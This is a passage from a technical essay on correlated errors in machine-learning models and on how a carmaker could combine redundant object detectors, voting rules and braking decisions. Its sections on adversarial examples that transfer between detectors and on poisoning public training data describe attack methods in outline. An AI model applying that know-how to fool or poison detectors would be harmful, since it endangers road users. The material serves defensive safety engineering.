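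Guo's attempt to find wrong labels automatically shows that models may be poor at checking labels on images that are hard for models to classify. Two large vision-language models, which take images and text as input, judged whether benchmark labels were right. On difficult ImageNet photographs, they found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a collection of images that an earlier network had misclassified, a human annotator could decide on 140 images and found wrong labels on 10% of them, or about 14. The two models together flagged only one of these errors. This is a small sample with one annotator, and the models were checking labels, not producing them as a teacher does, but a teacher could easily have the same weakness.

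The simplest remedy is to have people label one of the two datasets without seeing the teacher's output. If that costs too much, the carmaker could use two teachers with separate training histories and have people check a random sample of each teacher's labels. Checking only the images on which a teacher is uncertain would miss its confident mistakes.

### A shared backbone

The two detectors may also share a backbone, a network already trained on a large general collection that turns an image into a list of numbers. Write $g(x)$ for the backbone's output and $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the parts that the carmaker trains on its two datasets. If the backbone stays fixed and gives the same output for an unlit cyclist $x$ and an empty road $x'$, then

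$$g(x)=g(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad h_1(g(x))=h_1(g(x'))\ \text{ and }\ h_2(g(x))=h_2(g(x'))$$

Neither detector can then tell the two scenes apart, whatever data it is later trained on. Training the backbone along with the rest of the detector can restore the distinction if the new dataset contains examples that require it.

A shared pretraining dataset can cause similar trouble even when the backbones differ. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) tested ImageNet-trained networks with various architectures on generated images that showed a clearly visible object alongside a misleading feature. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, recognised a peafowl in every image without the misleading feature, but in only 4.6% of images that also showed firemen. ConvNeXt-Small, a much newer design, fell from 100% to 92.9%. When a Bernese mountain dog appeared near shrimp and pasta, AlexNet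 fell from 96% to 23% and ConvNeXt-Small from 96% to 78%. The same features misled both networks, though they misled ConvNeXt-Small less often.

The closest measurement of how a shared starting model affects errors comes from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared two Meta models, one of which can process images and builds on a related text-only model. When both models got a multiple-choice text question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

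A buyer therefore can't assume that detectors from different suppliers have different origins. The carmaker should ask each supplier which backbone it used and what data that backbone was trained on, then run both detectors on the same difficult images. If their wrong answers almost all match, the carmaker has reason to ask again.

### Inputs that do not contain the answer

No amount of training lets a model recover information that the image does not contain. Let $X$ be the image and $y$ a possible correct answer. The lowest error rate that any model can achieve from the image alone is

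$$e_{\min}=E\Big[1-\max_y P(y\mid X)\Big]$$

Suppose a pattern of dark pixels comes from a cyclist 30% of the time and from an empty road 70% of the time. The most accurate answer is "empty road", which is wrong 30% of the time. Any two detectors that learn to give this answer make exactly the same errors on this pattern.

Meding and colleagues built an artificial case of this kind from images of pure noise, in 100 classes that differed only in how widely the pixel values varied. Neighbouring classes become harder to tell apart as the variation grows, and a mathematical measure of their overlap predicted the accuracy for each class very well. As with photographs, many images were either trivial or impossible for the networks.

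With real objects, it is harder to tell whether a model lacked information or training. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested classifiers on generated images that became harder step by step, and every model lost accuracy. When lighting varied, the ViT-B/16 architecture was right 91% of the time with CLIP training and 77% without it, so some of the errors in poor light were evidently avoidable. When objects were partly hidden, the figures were 85% and 80%. But CLIP training did not help ResNet-101, which did equally well with and without it under varied lighting and 11 percentage points worse with it when objects were partly hidden.

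In the carmaker's system, both detectors use one camera. If mud covers the lens, both receive the same useless image, so the lower bound on the error rate applies to the pair as well as to each detector. The best remedy is a sensor that fails under different conditions, such as a radar that doesn't need light. The ship's engine experiment gives some support for this, since networks given pressure readings shared few errors with networks given temperature readings. Without a second sensor, the car can at least check for a blocked or overexposed image, report it and slow down, which is better than acting on two matching reports of an empty road.

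### Overlapping web data

Datasets that developers collect separately from the public web may contain much of the same material. Removing exact and near duplicates is a sensible first step, but the remaining material can still reflect the same habits among the people who produced it. If people mostly photograph cyclists in sunshine, two collections with no photograph in common will both contain few cyclists in the dark.

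*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows that models can share an error that has little to do with the image. In its examples, three separately trained vision-language models with different image-processing networks gave the same confident wrong answer, which did not depend on the relevant part of the picture. A plausible explanation is that all three had learned the usual answer from similar text. The examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

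*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured shared forecasting errors in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies and have since been replaced by newer models. The models estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro suggests overlapping web data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as causes, but did not test them separately.

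The figure also overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). All three models share the same outcome, which pushes their errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who always predicted 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge or bias. A high correlation between such errors is therefore weak evidence that the models learned the same mistakes from the same web pages.

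For a detector, the surest remedy is to train one channel on footage that the developer or a trusted partner recorded and never published. If both channels need web images, the developer should record each image's source and compare the two collections before training.

### Altered images that fool several models

An attacker can cause a joint failure on purpose. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the carmaker's first detector and can calculate how its score for "cyclist" responds to each pixel. These responses form a list of numbers, the gradient $g_1$. To lower the score as efficiently as possible, the attacker changes the image by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction opposite to $g_1$. The score of the second detector, with gradient $g_2$, then changes by approximately

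$$\Delta s_2\approx-\varepsilon\,\lVert g_2\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of about 786,000 numbers. Two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.001, so the alteration would have almost no effect on the second detector if the two detectors were sensitive to unrelated directions. But the detectors do the same job and may both respond to wheels, frames and riders. An attacker could then lower the second detector's score without seeing that detector or its training data. If the cosine is 0.3, an alteration aimed at the first detector needs to be only about three times as large as one aimed at the second to lower the second's score by the same amount.

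Meding and colleagues cite earlier findings that different models have very similar decision boundaries and that adversarial examples transfer between classes of models. They did not measure the transfer rate, which is the share of images altered to fool one model that also fool another. If 1,000 altered images fool the first detector and 300 of them also fool the second, the rate is 30%. The rate depends on the size of the alteration, the method of attack and the models, so the carmaker has to measure it on its own two detectors. It should subtract the images that the second detector got wrong before they were altered. It should also test attacks aimed at both detectors at once, because an attacker who can copy both doesn't need to rely on transfer.

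*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) recorded models' wrong answers on 500 unaltered images and checked whether each model repeated them after the images changed. Models repeated widely shared errors more often than less common ones. In one set of tests, they repeated 61% of the wrong answers that at least three quarters of the models from other families had also given, and 27% of those that at most one quarter had given. In another set, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison did not account for the models' confidence, so it doesn't establish that sharing an error makes it persist.

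### Poisoned public data

Attackers can also tamper with training data before anybody collects it. Suppose an attacker publishes 1,000 images of cyclists with a particular patch and captions them as empty road. If two developers each collect a random tenth of all public images, each gets about 100 of the poisoned images, but only about ten appear in both datasets. Removing those shared images would still leave about 90 in each dataset.

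Deep Partition Aggregation limits the damage from a fixed number of planted images because each image can affect only one network. That guarantee doesn't help two developers who each train a single detector, since a few poisoned images in each collection are enough to affect both detectors. Keeping one data source off the open web is more effective, as long as the people who record and label it don't rely on a poisoned teacher model or backbone.

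### Whether better models become more alike

Kim and colleagues tested whether more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using over 350 language models. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

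More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. The published regression for Helm predicts that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if each is one standard deviation less accurate. Having the same developer added only two percentage points. The models differed in training data, architecture and size all at once, and the regression did not measure how much their training data overlapped.

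*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. Its preliminary analysis suggests that instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, strengthens the trend.

Stronger models can agree on a larger share of their joint errors and still make fewer identical errors overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 52% of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 8% and give the same wrong answer on 74% of those. Identical errors fall from 10.4% of questions to 5.9%. But comparing answers would reveal only 26% of the strong pair's joint errors, compared with 48% of the weak pair's. Comparison therefore becomes less useful as better models make the system more accurate.

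Wrong answer keys could produce some of the trend. Suppose a test has 20 questions whose listed answer is wrong. Two weak models both give the true answer to these and are marked wrong. They also fail together on 180 sound questions and choose the same wrong option on a third of them, so they appear to agree on 80 of 200 joint errors, or 40%. Two stronger models also give the true answer to the 20 faulty questions, but they fail together on only 30 sound ones. They too choose the same wrong option on a third of those, so they appear to agree on 30 of 50 joint errors, or 60%. The two pairs agree at the same rate on the sound questions they fail. Kim and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish this from real convergence, and Guo's results give good reason to check.

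Models also agree because some wrong answers are more likely than others. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) found that 94.2% of a vision-language model's mistakes on closely related image classes repeated a confusion from an earlier set of its errors, with the same true class and the same wrong one. This result covers repetition within one model, but if a second model represents the same classes as similar, the two will often give the same wrong answer when both fail.

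Better models still remove many errors. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared a decade of models that describe images in words. The newest kind made fewer mistakes of every type the study examined, including missed objects and invented ones. The only type that remained significant was descriptions that seemed to rely on different parts of the image than people use. The study compared models with people and did not count how often two models failed on the same image.

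### When every model in a large group fails

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted failures shared by a whole group. The group had 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model was wrong on 16.4%, so for nearly a third of its errors no other model had the right answer either. (Nobody should treat the 17 as certain failures before checking their answer keys.)

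Chen also tried to predict this number from the correlations between pairs of models. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairs predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. Pairwise figures alone cannot determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. In one case, either none or exactly two of them fail on every input, with all four combinations equally likely. In another, either exactly one or all three fail, again with four equally likely combinations. The pairwise figures are the same in both cases, but all three models fail together 0% of the time in the first and 25% of the time in the second.

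Chen's explanation is that a few questions defeat every model at once. If a share $\pi$ of inputs does so, and each model errs independently at rate $a$ on the rest, then $m$ models all fail with probability

$$\beta(m)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,a^m$$

With $\pi=2\%$ and $a=5\%$, two models both fail on 2.2% of inputs, and ten models all fail on 2.0%. Adding more models of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 2%, because only removing the common cause would reduce $\pi$.

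The format of the questions also affected whether all the models failed together. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, every model failed on the same ten. Lucky guesses probably explain the difference, since with many models and four options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer. Tests of detectors with only a few classes can hide shared weaknesses in the same way if they count an image as safe whenever any one of many detectors was right.

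Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail on different questions. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' texts helped to compress each other:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

$C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, and $xy$ is texts $x$ and $y$ joined. The distance is close to zero if one text adds almost nothing new to the other. Tieman and Markou corrected for how often each character occurs, then compared this distance with shared wrong answers on ten other tests.

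Pairs whose texts differed more shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten tests. The index of shared errors, which corrects for tempting wrong answers, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. The association is modest, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. It could help developers narrow down a long list of candidates, but they would still need to measure joint failures directly.

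### From language models to detectors

These studies show that having different suppliers is poor evidence that models' errors are independent. The mathematics of joint failure in groups of three or more applies unchanged to detectors, but the percentages don't, because language models learn largely from public text, whereas a carmaker can record its own roads and keep the footage private. The questions in Kim and colleagues' study also came with a set of wrong answers to choose from, and no written question is unanswerable the way a black image is. None of the studies varied the training data alone, so they can't show how many errors a second data source would catch.

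Image models also show a less consistent link between accuracy and similarity of errors than language models do. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that training ALIGN on ImageNet's labels made it more accurate and its errors more like ResNet-50's, but BiT-1k was more accurate than EfficientNet-B3 and its errors were less like ResNet-50's. A carmaker that improves both detectors will therefore have to measure their joint failures again, because it can't tell from the old correlation or the new accuracy whether their errors have become more alike.

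## Turning disagreement between models into a safe response

Suppose the carmaker's detector misses a cyclist on an unlit road, but the street-camera detector running in the same car finds them. The second detector prevents a collision only if the car acts on its detection. For every camera frame, the system has to work out which outputs refer to the same object, compare them and resolve any disagreement. It then has to choose whether to drive on, slow down, stop or hand over to a person.

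### Matching the outputs

A classifier gives one answer per image, so comparing two classifiers is easy. A detector gives a list of boxes with class labels, and two detectors rarely draw exactly the same box around the same object. Engineers usually measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b_1,b_2)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(b_1\cap b_2)}{\mathrm{area}(b_1\cup b_2)}$$

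In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Shunsuke Nagao and Fumio Machida use an IoU threshold of 0.5 for a match. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a distance $s$, their IoU is $(w-s)/(w+s)$, where $w$ is their width, so they match if the shift is no more than a third of the width.

Matching gets harder when the detectors use different cameras. Nagao and Machida simulated a car with five forward-facing cameras, 30 cm apart. Between two neighbouring cameras, the image of a pedestrian half a metre wide shifts by 60% of its width, at any distance. The IoU is 0.25, so a simple comparison would treat two correct detections as two different pedestrians. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the IoU is 0.71 and the boxes match. Unless the system corrects for camera positions, it will find disagreements where both detectors are right.

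The response also depends on whether the system matches boxes by position alone or by position and class. If one detector reports a cyclist and the other a motorcycle in the same place, matching on both makes them look like two objects, each found by only one detector. Matching on position alone shows that both detectors found something and disagree only about its class, so the car can brake for it and determine the class later.

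### What two networks can do with a disagreement

The simplest rule for two classifiers is to accept an answer when they agree and otherwise return "undecided". *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes the purpose of such mechanisms as turning wrong answers into omissions, which a safety-critical system can handle more easily. The mechanism should withhold as many wrong answers and as few right ones as possible.

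Doran and Reif applied this rule to MNIST digits. One of their convolutional networks, with one-bit weights and signals, misclassified 0.42% of the 10,000 test images on its own. They paired it with a fully connected network of the same precision, and also with a two-bit convolutional network. The partners differed from it in architecture or precision, but not in data.

| Partner of the convolutional network | Right answer accepted (%) | Wrong answer accepted (%) | Undecided (%) |
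|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.58 | 0.42 | – |
| Fully connected, one-bit | 98.23 | 0.19 | 1.58 |
| Convolutional, two-bit | 99.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The fully connected partner exposed 23 of the convolutional network's 42 errors, compared with 18 for the two-bit partner. But the published rates imply that the convolutional network was right on 135 of the 158 images left undecided with the fully connected partner, and on only 12 of the 30 left undecided with the two-bit partner. The fully connected partner, which differed more from the convolutional network, therefore caught five more errors and withheld 123 more correct answers, mostly because it was much less accurate.

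A system that must always answer can add the two networks' scores instead. For the two convolutional networks, this left no images undecided and gave 37 errors. The networks had agreed on 24 of these errors, and the other 13 came from the 30 images that the comparison had left undecided. Adding the scores was right on only 17 of those 30, so a car that can slow down is better off using the disagreement as a warning.

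Doran and Reif also tried making a single network return "uncertain" when the gap between its two highest scores was below a set minimum. This reduced wrong answers only slightly and increased uncertain ones.

### When a vote suppresses the right answer

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't reveal which. A third model can break the tie, so the system can continue with the majority answer. This works well if errors are scattered, but a third model can make things worse if the errors come from training.

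Suppose the carmaker's detector reports an empty road, the street-camera detector reports a cyclist, and the car slows down because they disagree. The carmaker then adds a third detector, trained on another sample from its own drivers, and switches to majority voting. If the new detector also misses the cyclist, the vote is two to one for an empty road, and the car no longer slows down.

Something similar happened in November 2014, when two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 froze as it climbed over northern Spain with 109 people on board. All three sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, were the same model. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, the two frozen sensors stayed at about 4.5 degrees for an hour and a half.

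The flight computers compare each reading with the mean of all three and reject one that deviates too far. If two sensors read $a$ and the third reads $b$, the mean is $(2a+b)/3$. The lone reading is $\tfrac{2}{3}|a-b|$ from the mean and the other two are only $\tfrac{1}{3}|a-b|$ from it, so the lone sensor always reaches the limit first, even if it is the only one working. On this flight the computers rejected the working sensor. They had already pushed the nose down in response to the frozen sensors, and the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute before the captain stopped the descent.

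Technicians on the ground looked at the transmitted readings and suspected the two that agreed. A working sensor's reading should vary during a flight, so a constant value is suspicious however many sensors report it. A car can make a similar check by tracking objects from frame to frame. If a cyclist was 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago, two detectors that now report an empty road are probably both wrong.

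*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* is more optimistic about voting. It borrows from methods that let a group of computers reach a sound decision even if some send false or malicious messages. It proposes $3f+1$ modules to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, so four modules would tolerate one fault, and three would have to agree. But if two of the four detectors were trained on data from the same source, both can fail on the same cyclist at night, which is one more fault than the design tolerates.

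In one example, four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on. The example assumes that the fifth module is wrong. If that module is the only one that learned to recognise people in such conditions, a car that follows the majority would hit a person.

Majorities are more trustworthy when wrong answers scatter, and Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out how much scatter is needed. Let $p$ be the share of votes for the right answer, and suppose no single wrong answer gets more than $1/L$ of the wrong votes. The most popular wrong answer then has a share of at most

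$$\frac{1-p}{L}\le\frac{1}{L}$$

of all votes, so any answer with a share above $1/L$ must be right. If $L$ is 2, a simple majority is enough. If all the wrong votes can go to one answer, $L$ is 1 and even a unanimous vote proves nothing. A detector that decides only between "cyclist" and "no cyclist" is always in this position.

The result applies to shares over a very large number of votes. With few votes, the winner's share is misleadingly high. For example, if three voters each toss a coin to choose between two answers, the winning answer gets 75% of the votes on average. Khanbayov and Kurban tested one vision-language model at a time on charts redrawn in different styles, so only the inputs varied. When the most common answer was wrong, $L$ was typically between 1.33 and 1.5, which would require agreement of about 67% to 75%.

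Developers can also give some models' votes more weight than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives more weight to models with a lower safety risk. With only two detectors and unequal weights, the one with more weight decides every yes-or-no disagreement, so the other never changes the result. If most of the test images show daylight, weights based on average performance would also favour the carmaker's detector at night, so the weights would have to change with the conditions.

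### Three rules for merging detections

Nagao and Machida describe three ways to merge the outputs of $N$ detectors. The affirmative rule keeps an object if any detector finds it, the consensus rule if at least $N/2$ do, and the unanimous rule only if all do. Another paper defines consensus differently, and with two detectors the two definitions have opposite effects on safety. Under Nagao and Machida's definition, one of the two detectors is enough, so consensus is the same as the affirmative rule. *Evaluating object detector ensembles for improving the robustness of artifact detection* (2022), which combines two detectors of different architecture for endoscopy video, requires a majority, so consensus is the same as the unanimous rule.

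Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of cyclists, including 1% that both miss. The affirmative rule misses only that 1%. The unanimous rule misses every cyclist that either detector misses, which is $2+2-1=3\%$.

The affirmative rule produces more false alarms than the unanimous rule. Suppose each detector reports a nonexistent cyclist in 1% of empty scenes, and both report one in the same place in 0.2% of them. The affirmative rule then gives a false alarm in $1+1-0.2=1.8\%$ of empty scenes, and the unanimous rule in 0.2%.

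The table adds a third detector with the same error rates. It assumes that every pair shares errors at the rates just given, that all three miss the same cyclist 0.8% of the time, and that all three give the same false alarm in 0.1% of empty scenes.

| Detectors and rule | Cyclists missed (%) | Empty scenes with a false alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 2 | 1 |
| Two, affirmative | 1 | 1.8 |
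| Two, unanimous | 3 | 0.2 |
| Three, affirmative | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Three, at least two must report | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Three, unanimous | 3.8 | 0.1 |

With two detectors, either rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In this example, three detectors with a majority rule reduce both. But they miss more cyclists than two detectors under the affirmative rule, so a carmaker that cares most about missed cyclists shouldn't pay for a third detector if it plans to use the majority rule.

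None of these rules can recover a cyclist whom every detector misses, because detectors that miss an object all output nothing for it and therefore agree. In the digit test, by contrast, the convolutional and fully connected networks were both wrong on 25 images but gave different wrong digits on six of them, which exposed those six errors. Experiments with many-class classifiers will therefore tend to overstate how many joint failures a comparison of detectors can expose.

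### Coverage and certainty

An engineer choosing between pairs of detectors would like to know how well they complement each other before settling on a rule. Nagao and Machida propose two measures for this. For an image $x$, let $E_i(x)$ be the errors of detector $i$, both misses and false alarms, and let $O(x)$ be all the real objects plus every detector's false alarms. Over a set $S$ of test images, coverage and certainty are

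$$\mathrm{Cov\_OD}=1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|},\qquad \mathrm{Cer\_OD}=1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

An image with nothing in $O(x)$ adds zero to both sums. Coverage falls when all the detectors make the same error, while certainty falls when any of them makes an error. For example, if an image shows a person that both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

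Nagao and Machida claim that the reliability of the combined system lies between certainty and coverage under any voting rule. They define reliability as the probability that the system outputs no error, and they allow rules that discard doubtful outputs. Under this definition, reliability can exceed coverage. In Doran and Reif's digit test, at least one of the two networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, was right on 99.75% of the images, which is the equivalent of coverage for a classifier. The pair accepted a wrong digit on 0.19% of the images, so its reliability was 99.81%. Reliability was higher than coverage because the pair discarded the six images on which the networks gave different wrong digits.

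If a withheld answer counts as a failure, the bounds hold for the affirmative, consensus and unanimous rules, but voting may not be able to get near the upper bound. Suppose one detector reports a real cyclist and also one that isn't there, while the other detector reports neither. Coverage is 100%, because one detector is right about each item. But each item gets only one vote out of two, so the affirmative rule accepts both and the unanimous rule rejects both, and the system is right about only one item under either rule.

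Coverage can also rise when the second detector corrects nothing. A detector that finds eight of ten objects and gives no false alarms has a coverage of 80%. If a second detector misses the same two objects and reports ten imaginary ones, the number of items in $O(x)$ doubles to 20 while the shared errors remain at two, so coverage rises to 90%. A carmaker should therefore count false alarms separately from real objects that every detector misses.

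### Results from a simulated car

Nagao and Machida tested their measures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 2,000 images from each of the five cameras. With the central camera, YOLOv8n alone had a coverage and a certainty of 0.81. When it also processed images from the other four cameras, coverage rose to 0.90 and certainty fell to 0.69. When five models with different architectures processed the central camera's images instead, coverage rose to 0.96 and certainty fell to 0.63. Nagao and Machida do not state which data the models were trained on, so the results cannot show the effect of changing the training data.

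FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, had the highest coverage of the 21 possible pairs from seven models, at 0.93. Pairs within the YOLO family had about 0.85. This fits the expectation that similar models share more errors.

The merged outputs improved much less. Nagao and Machida scored them by mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure from 0 to 1 that reflects misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588, the best pair 0.591 and the best group of three 0.593. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair but scored 0.551 under the affirmative rule, less than FCOS alone. The highest score, 0.609, came from four models under the consensus rule, which required at least two of them to detect an object.

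The mAP scores don't test the claimed bounds, because mAP measures something other than reliability. Every mAP in the study is below the corresponding certainty, which is supposed to be the lower bound on reliability.

Nagao and Machida recommend the affirmative or consensus rule when coverage is high, and the unanimous rule when certainty is high. Their results don't support using the unanimous rule, which had a lower mAP than the affirmative rule in all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three. They also suggest adding the model with the lowest certainty, since it behaves most differently from the existing ones. This makes sense only among models that are already accurate, because a detector that finds nothing would have the lowest certainty of any candidate.

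### Deciding whether to brake

The best rule depends on how much worse a missed cyclist is than a needless stop. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) describes methods that treat refusing to answer as a decision with its own cost and choose whatever has the lowest expected cost. The same reasoning works for braking. Let $q$ be the probability that a cyclist is really there when only one detector reports one, $c_m$ the cost of hitting a cyclist, and $c_b$ the cost of braking for nothing. The car should brake if

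$$q\,c_m>(1-q)\,c_b$$

This example uses the two invented detectors from the table and assumes that 1% of scenes contain a cyclist. Exactly one detector finds the cyclist in 2% of those scenes, or 0.02% of all scenes. Exactly one gives a false alarm in 1.6% of the empty scenes, or about 1.58% of all scenes. When only one detector reports a cyclist, the probability that the cyclist exists is therefore about 1.2%. Braking is still the right decision if hitting a cyclist is more than about 80 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, and few people would dispute that it is.

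The probability also depends on which detector made the report and when. At night, a cyclist reported only by the street-camera detector is much more likely to be real, because the carmaker's detector is known to miss cyclists then. A developer with enough labelled disagreements can estimate $q$ separately for each detector, by day and by night.

### Slowing down, stopping or handing over

Braking hard for every disagreement would be dangerous because another car may be following closely. If the disputed object is far ahead, the car can slow gently and check the next few frames. If the detectors disagree only on whether somebody is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the car can leave enough room for either. A full stop makes sense when the disputed object is close and in the car's path, but it is a poor response in the fast lane of a motorway.

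A system can also switch to a simpler mode that does not rely on the disputed information. The A321's crew eventually did this. Switching off the working sensor's air data unit had no effect, but switching off one of the frozen sensors' units put the flight controls into a mode with fewer automatic protections, and the aircraft flew normally again. According to the BFU, the manufacturer then told crews to turn off two of the three units if the same thing happened. A car might similarly drive slowly with a large safety margin, using radar to avoid obstacles without having to identify them.

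Handing over to a person works only if the person has time to respond. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes delays in such handovers during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a surge of requests delayed the replies, and some cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights.

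The requests did not come from disagreeing models, but a gap in training data could also make many cars in a fleet ask for help at once, because they all run the same detectors. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, this keeps about eight people busy. If the first snow of the winter makes every car ask ten times an hour, it keeps about 83 people busy. The car therefore needs a way to wait safely even if the reply is slow.

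### Computing, delay and needless stops

Two detectors of the same size need twice as much computation as one. If they run in parallel, the comparison has to wait for the slower one. On Doran and Reif's test board, the fully connected network took 8 microseconds per image, the one-bit convolutional network 328 and the two-bit network 1,161. Adding the fully connected network to the one-bit network caused almost no delay, while adding the two-bit network made the pair take about three and a half times as long as the one-bit network alone. The drawback of using the fully connected network was in the images that the pair left undecided.

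More elaborate voting adds further delay. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* describes a scheme in which all modules process the same frame and then wait for a joint decision before starting the next, and suggests a time limit in case a module fails to respond. At 50 km/h, a vote that takes a tenth of a second leaves a car 1.4 metres less in which to brake.

Even a low rate of disagreement produces many disagreements over a drive. At ten frames per second, the detectors process 36,000 frames an hour. The invented pair with separate gaps, in which each model was trained on a different source, disagreed on about 2.2% of inputs, which would be nearly 800 frames an hour. Many of these frames would come from the same few encounters, but the car still could not stop for every disagreement.

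A common-sense remedy is to act only if a disagreement lasts for, say, three frames in a row. This removes brief flickers but delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. It should keep most disagreements caused by a gap in one dataset, because the detector trained on that dataset tends to keep missing the cyclist while conditions stay the same. The car should respond to objects that are already close without waiting.

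### When the detectors disagree often

Frequent disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not what. The carmaker should have people label a random sample of the disputed frames and sort them by time of day, weather and type of object. If the street-camera detector causes most of the daytime disputes because it learned from cameras on poles, training it further on images from the car's own camera may help. If the carmaker's detector causes most of the disputes at night, its dataset needs night images.

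*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* suggests isolating, restarting or replacing a module that the others often outvote. Restarting may clear a hardware fault but not an error learned in training. Isolating the module could be worse, since a detector that the others regularly outvote at night may be the only one that can recognize cyclists in the dark.

Retraining all the detectors on the majority's labels for disputed frames can also spread the majority's errors. Khanbayov and Kurban tried something similar with a single model, using its most common answer across redrawn versions of each chart as the training label. Accuracy fell in all five runs, although they cite earlier work in which a comparable method improved results on natural images. For the carmaker's three detectors, retraining would teach the one that detects night cyclists to report an empty road, so the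 disagreements would disappear but the errors would remain.

Until people have labelled the frames and the developers have retrained the detectors, the carmaker can restrict where and when the car drives itself. If the detectors disagree especially often on unlit roads, a human should drive there. The car can also count disagreements as it drives, and slow down or ask the driver to take over when the count rises well above normal, before any one disputed object causes an emergency.

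## Tests in driving, rail and medical imaging

A direct test of asymmetric redundancy would count how often a second model, trained on other data, is right where the first makes an error caused by its training. Most tests on driving tasks have instead measured how well a group of models performs under attack or when one of them is damaged. A study of brain scans comes closer, but the researchers could not find out what data the first model was trained on.

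### Damaged detectors in a simulated car

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, drove a car behind another vehicle along a single-lane route in the CARLA simulator. The car used the small, medium and large versions of the YOLOv5 detector, and the researchers did not vary the training data.

They also made a damaged copy of each detector to imitate memory corruption or a cyberattack. A software tool picked a random layer of the network and changed weights in it, using random values between −100 and 300. Most weights in a trained network are far smaller than 1, so this is severe damage. The damage lasted for the whole drive, and one damaged detector filled the image with false boxes.

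The car accepted an output if at least two detectors agreed on it, whether it used two detectors or three. Detectors agreed if they gave the same label and their boxes had an IoU above 0.8. For two boxes of equal size, with one shifted sideways, this means a shift of less than a ninth of the box's width. If no two detectors agreed, the car received no new information and kept its current speed and steering.

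| Detectors in the car | Runs with a collision, out of 10 | Average frame of first collision |
|---|---|---|
| One undamaged | 0 | – |
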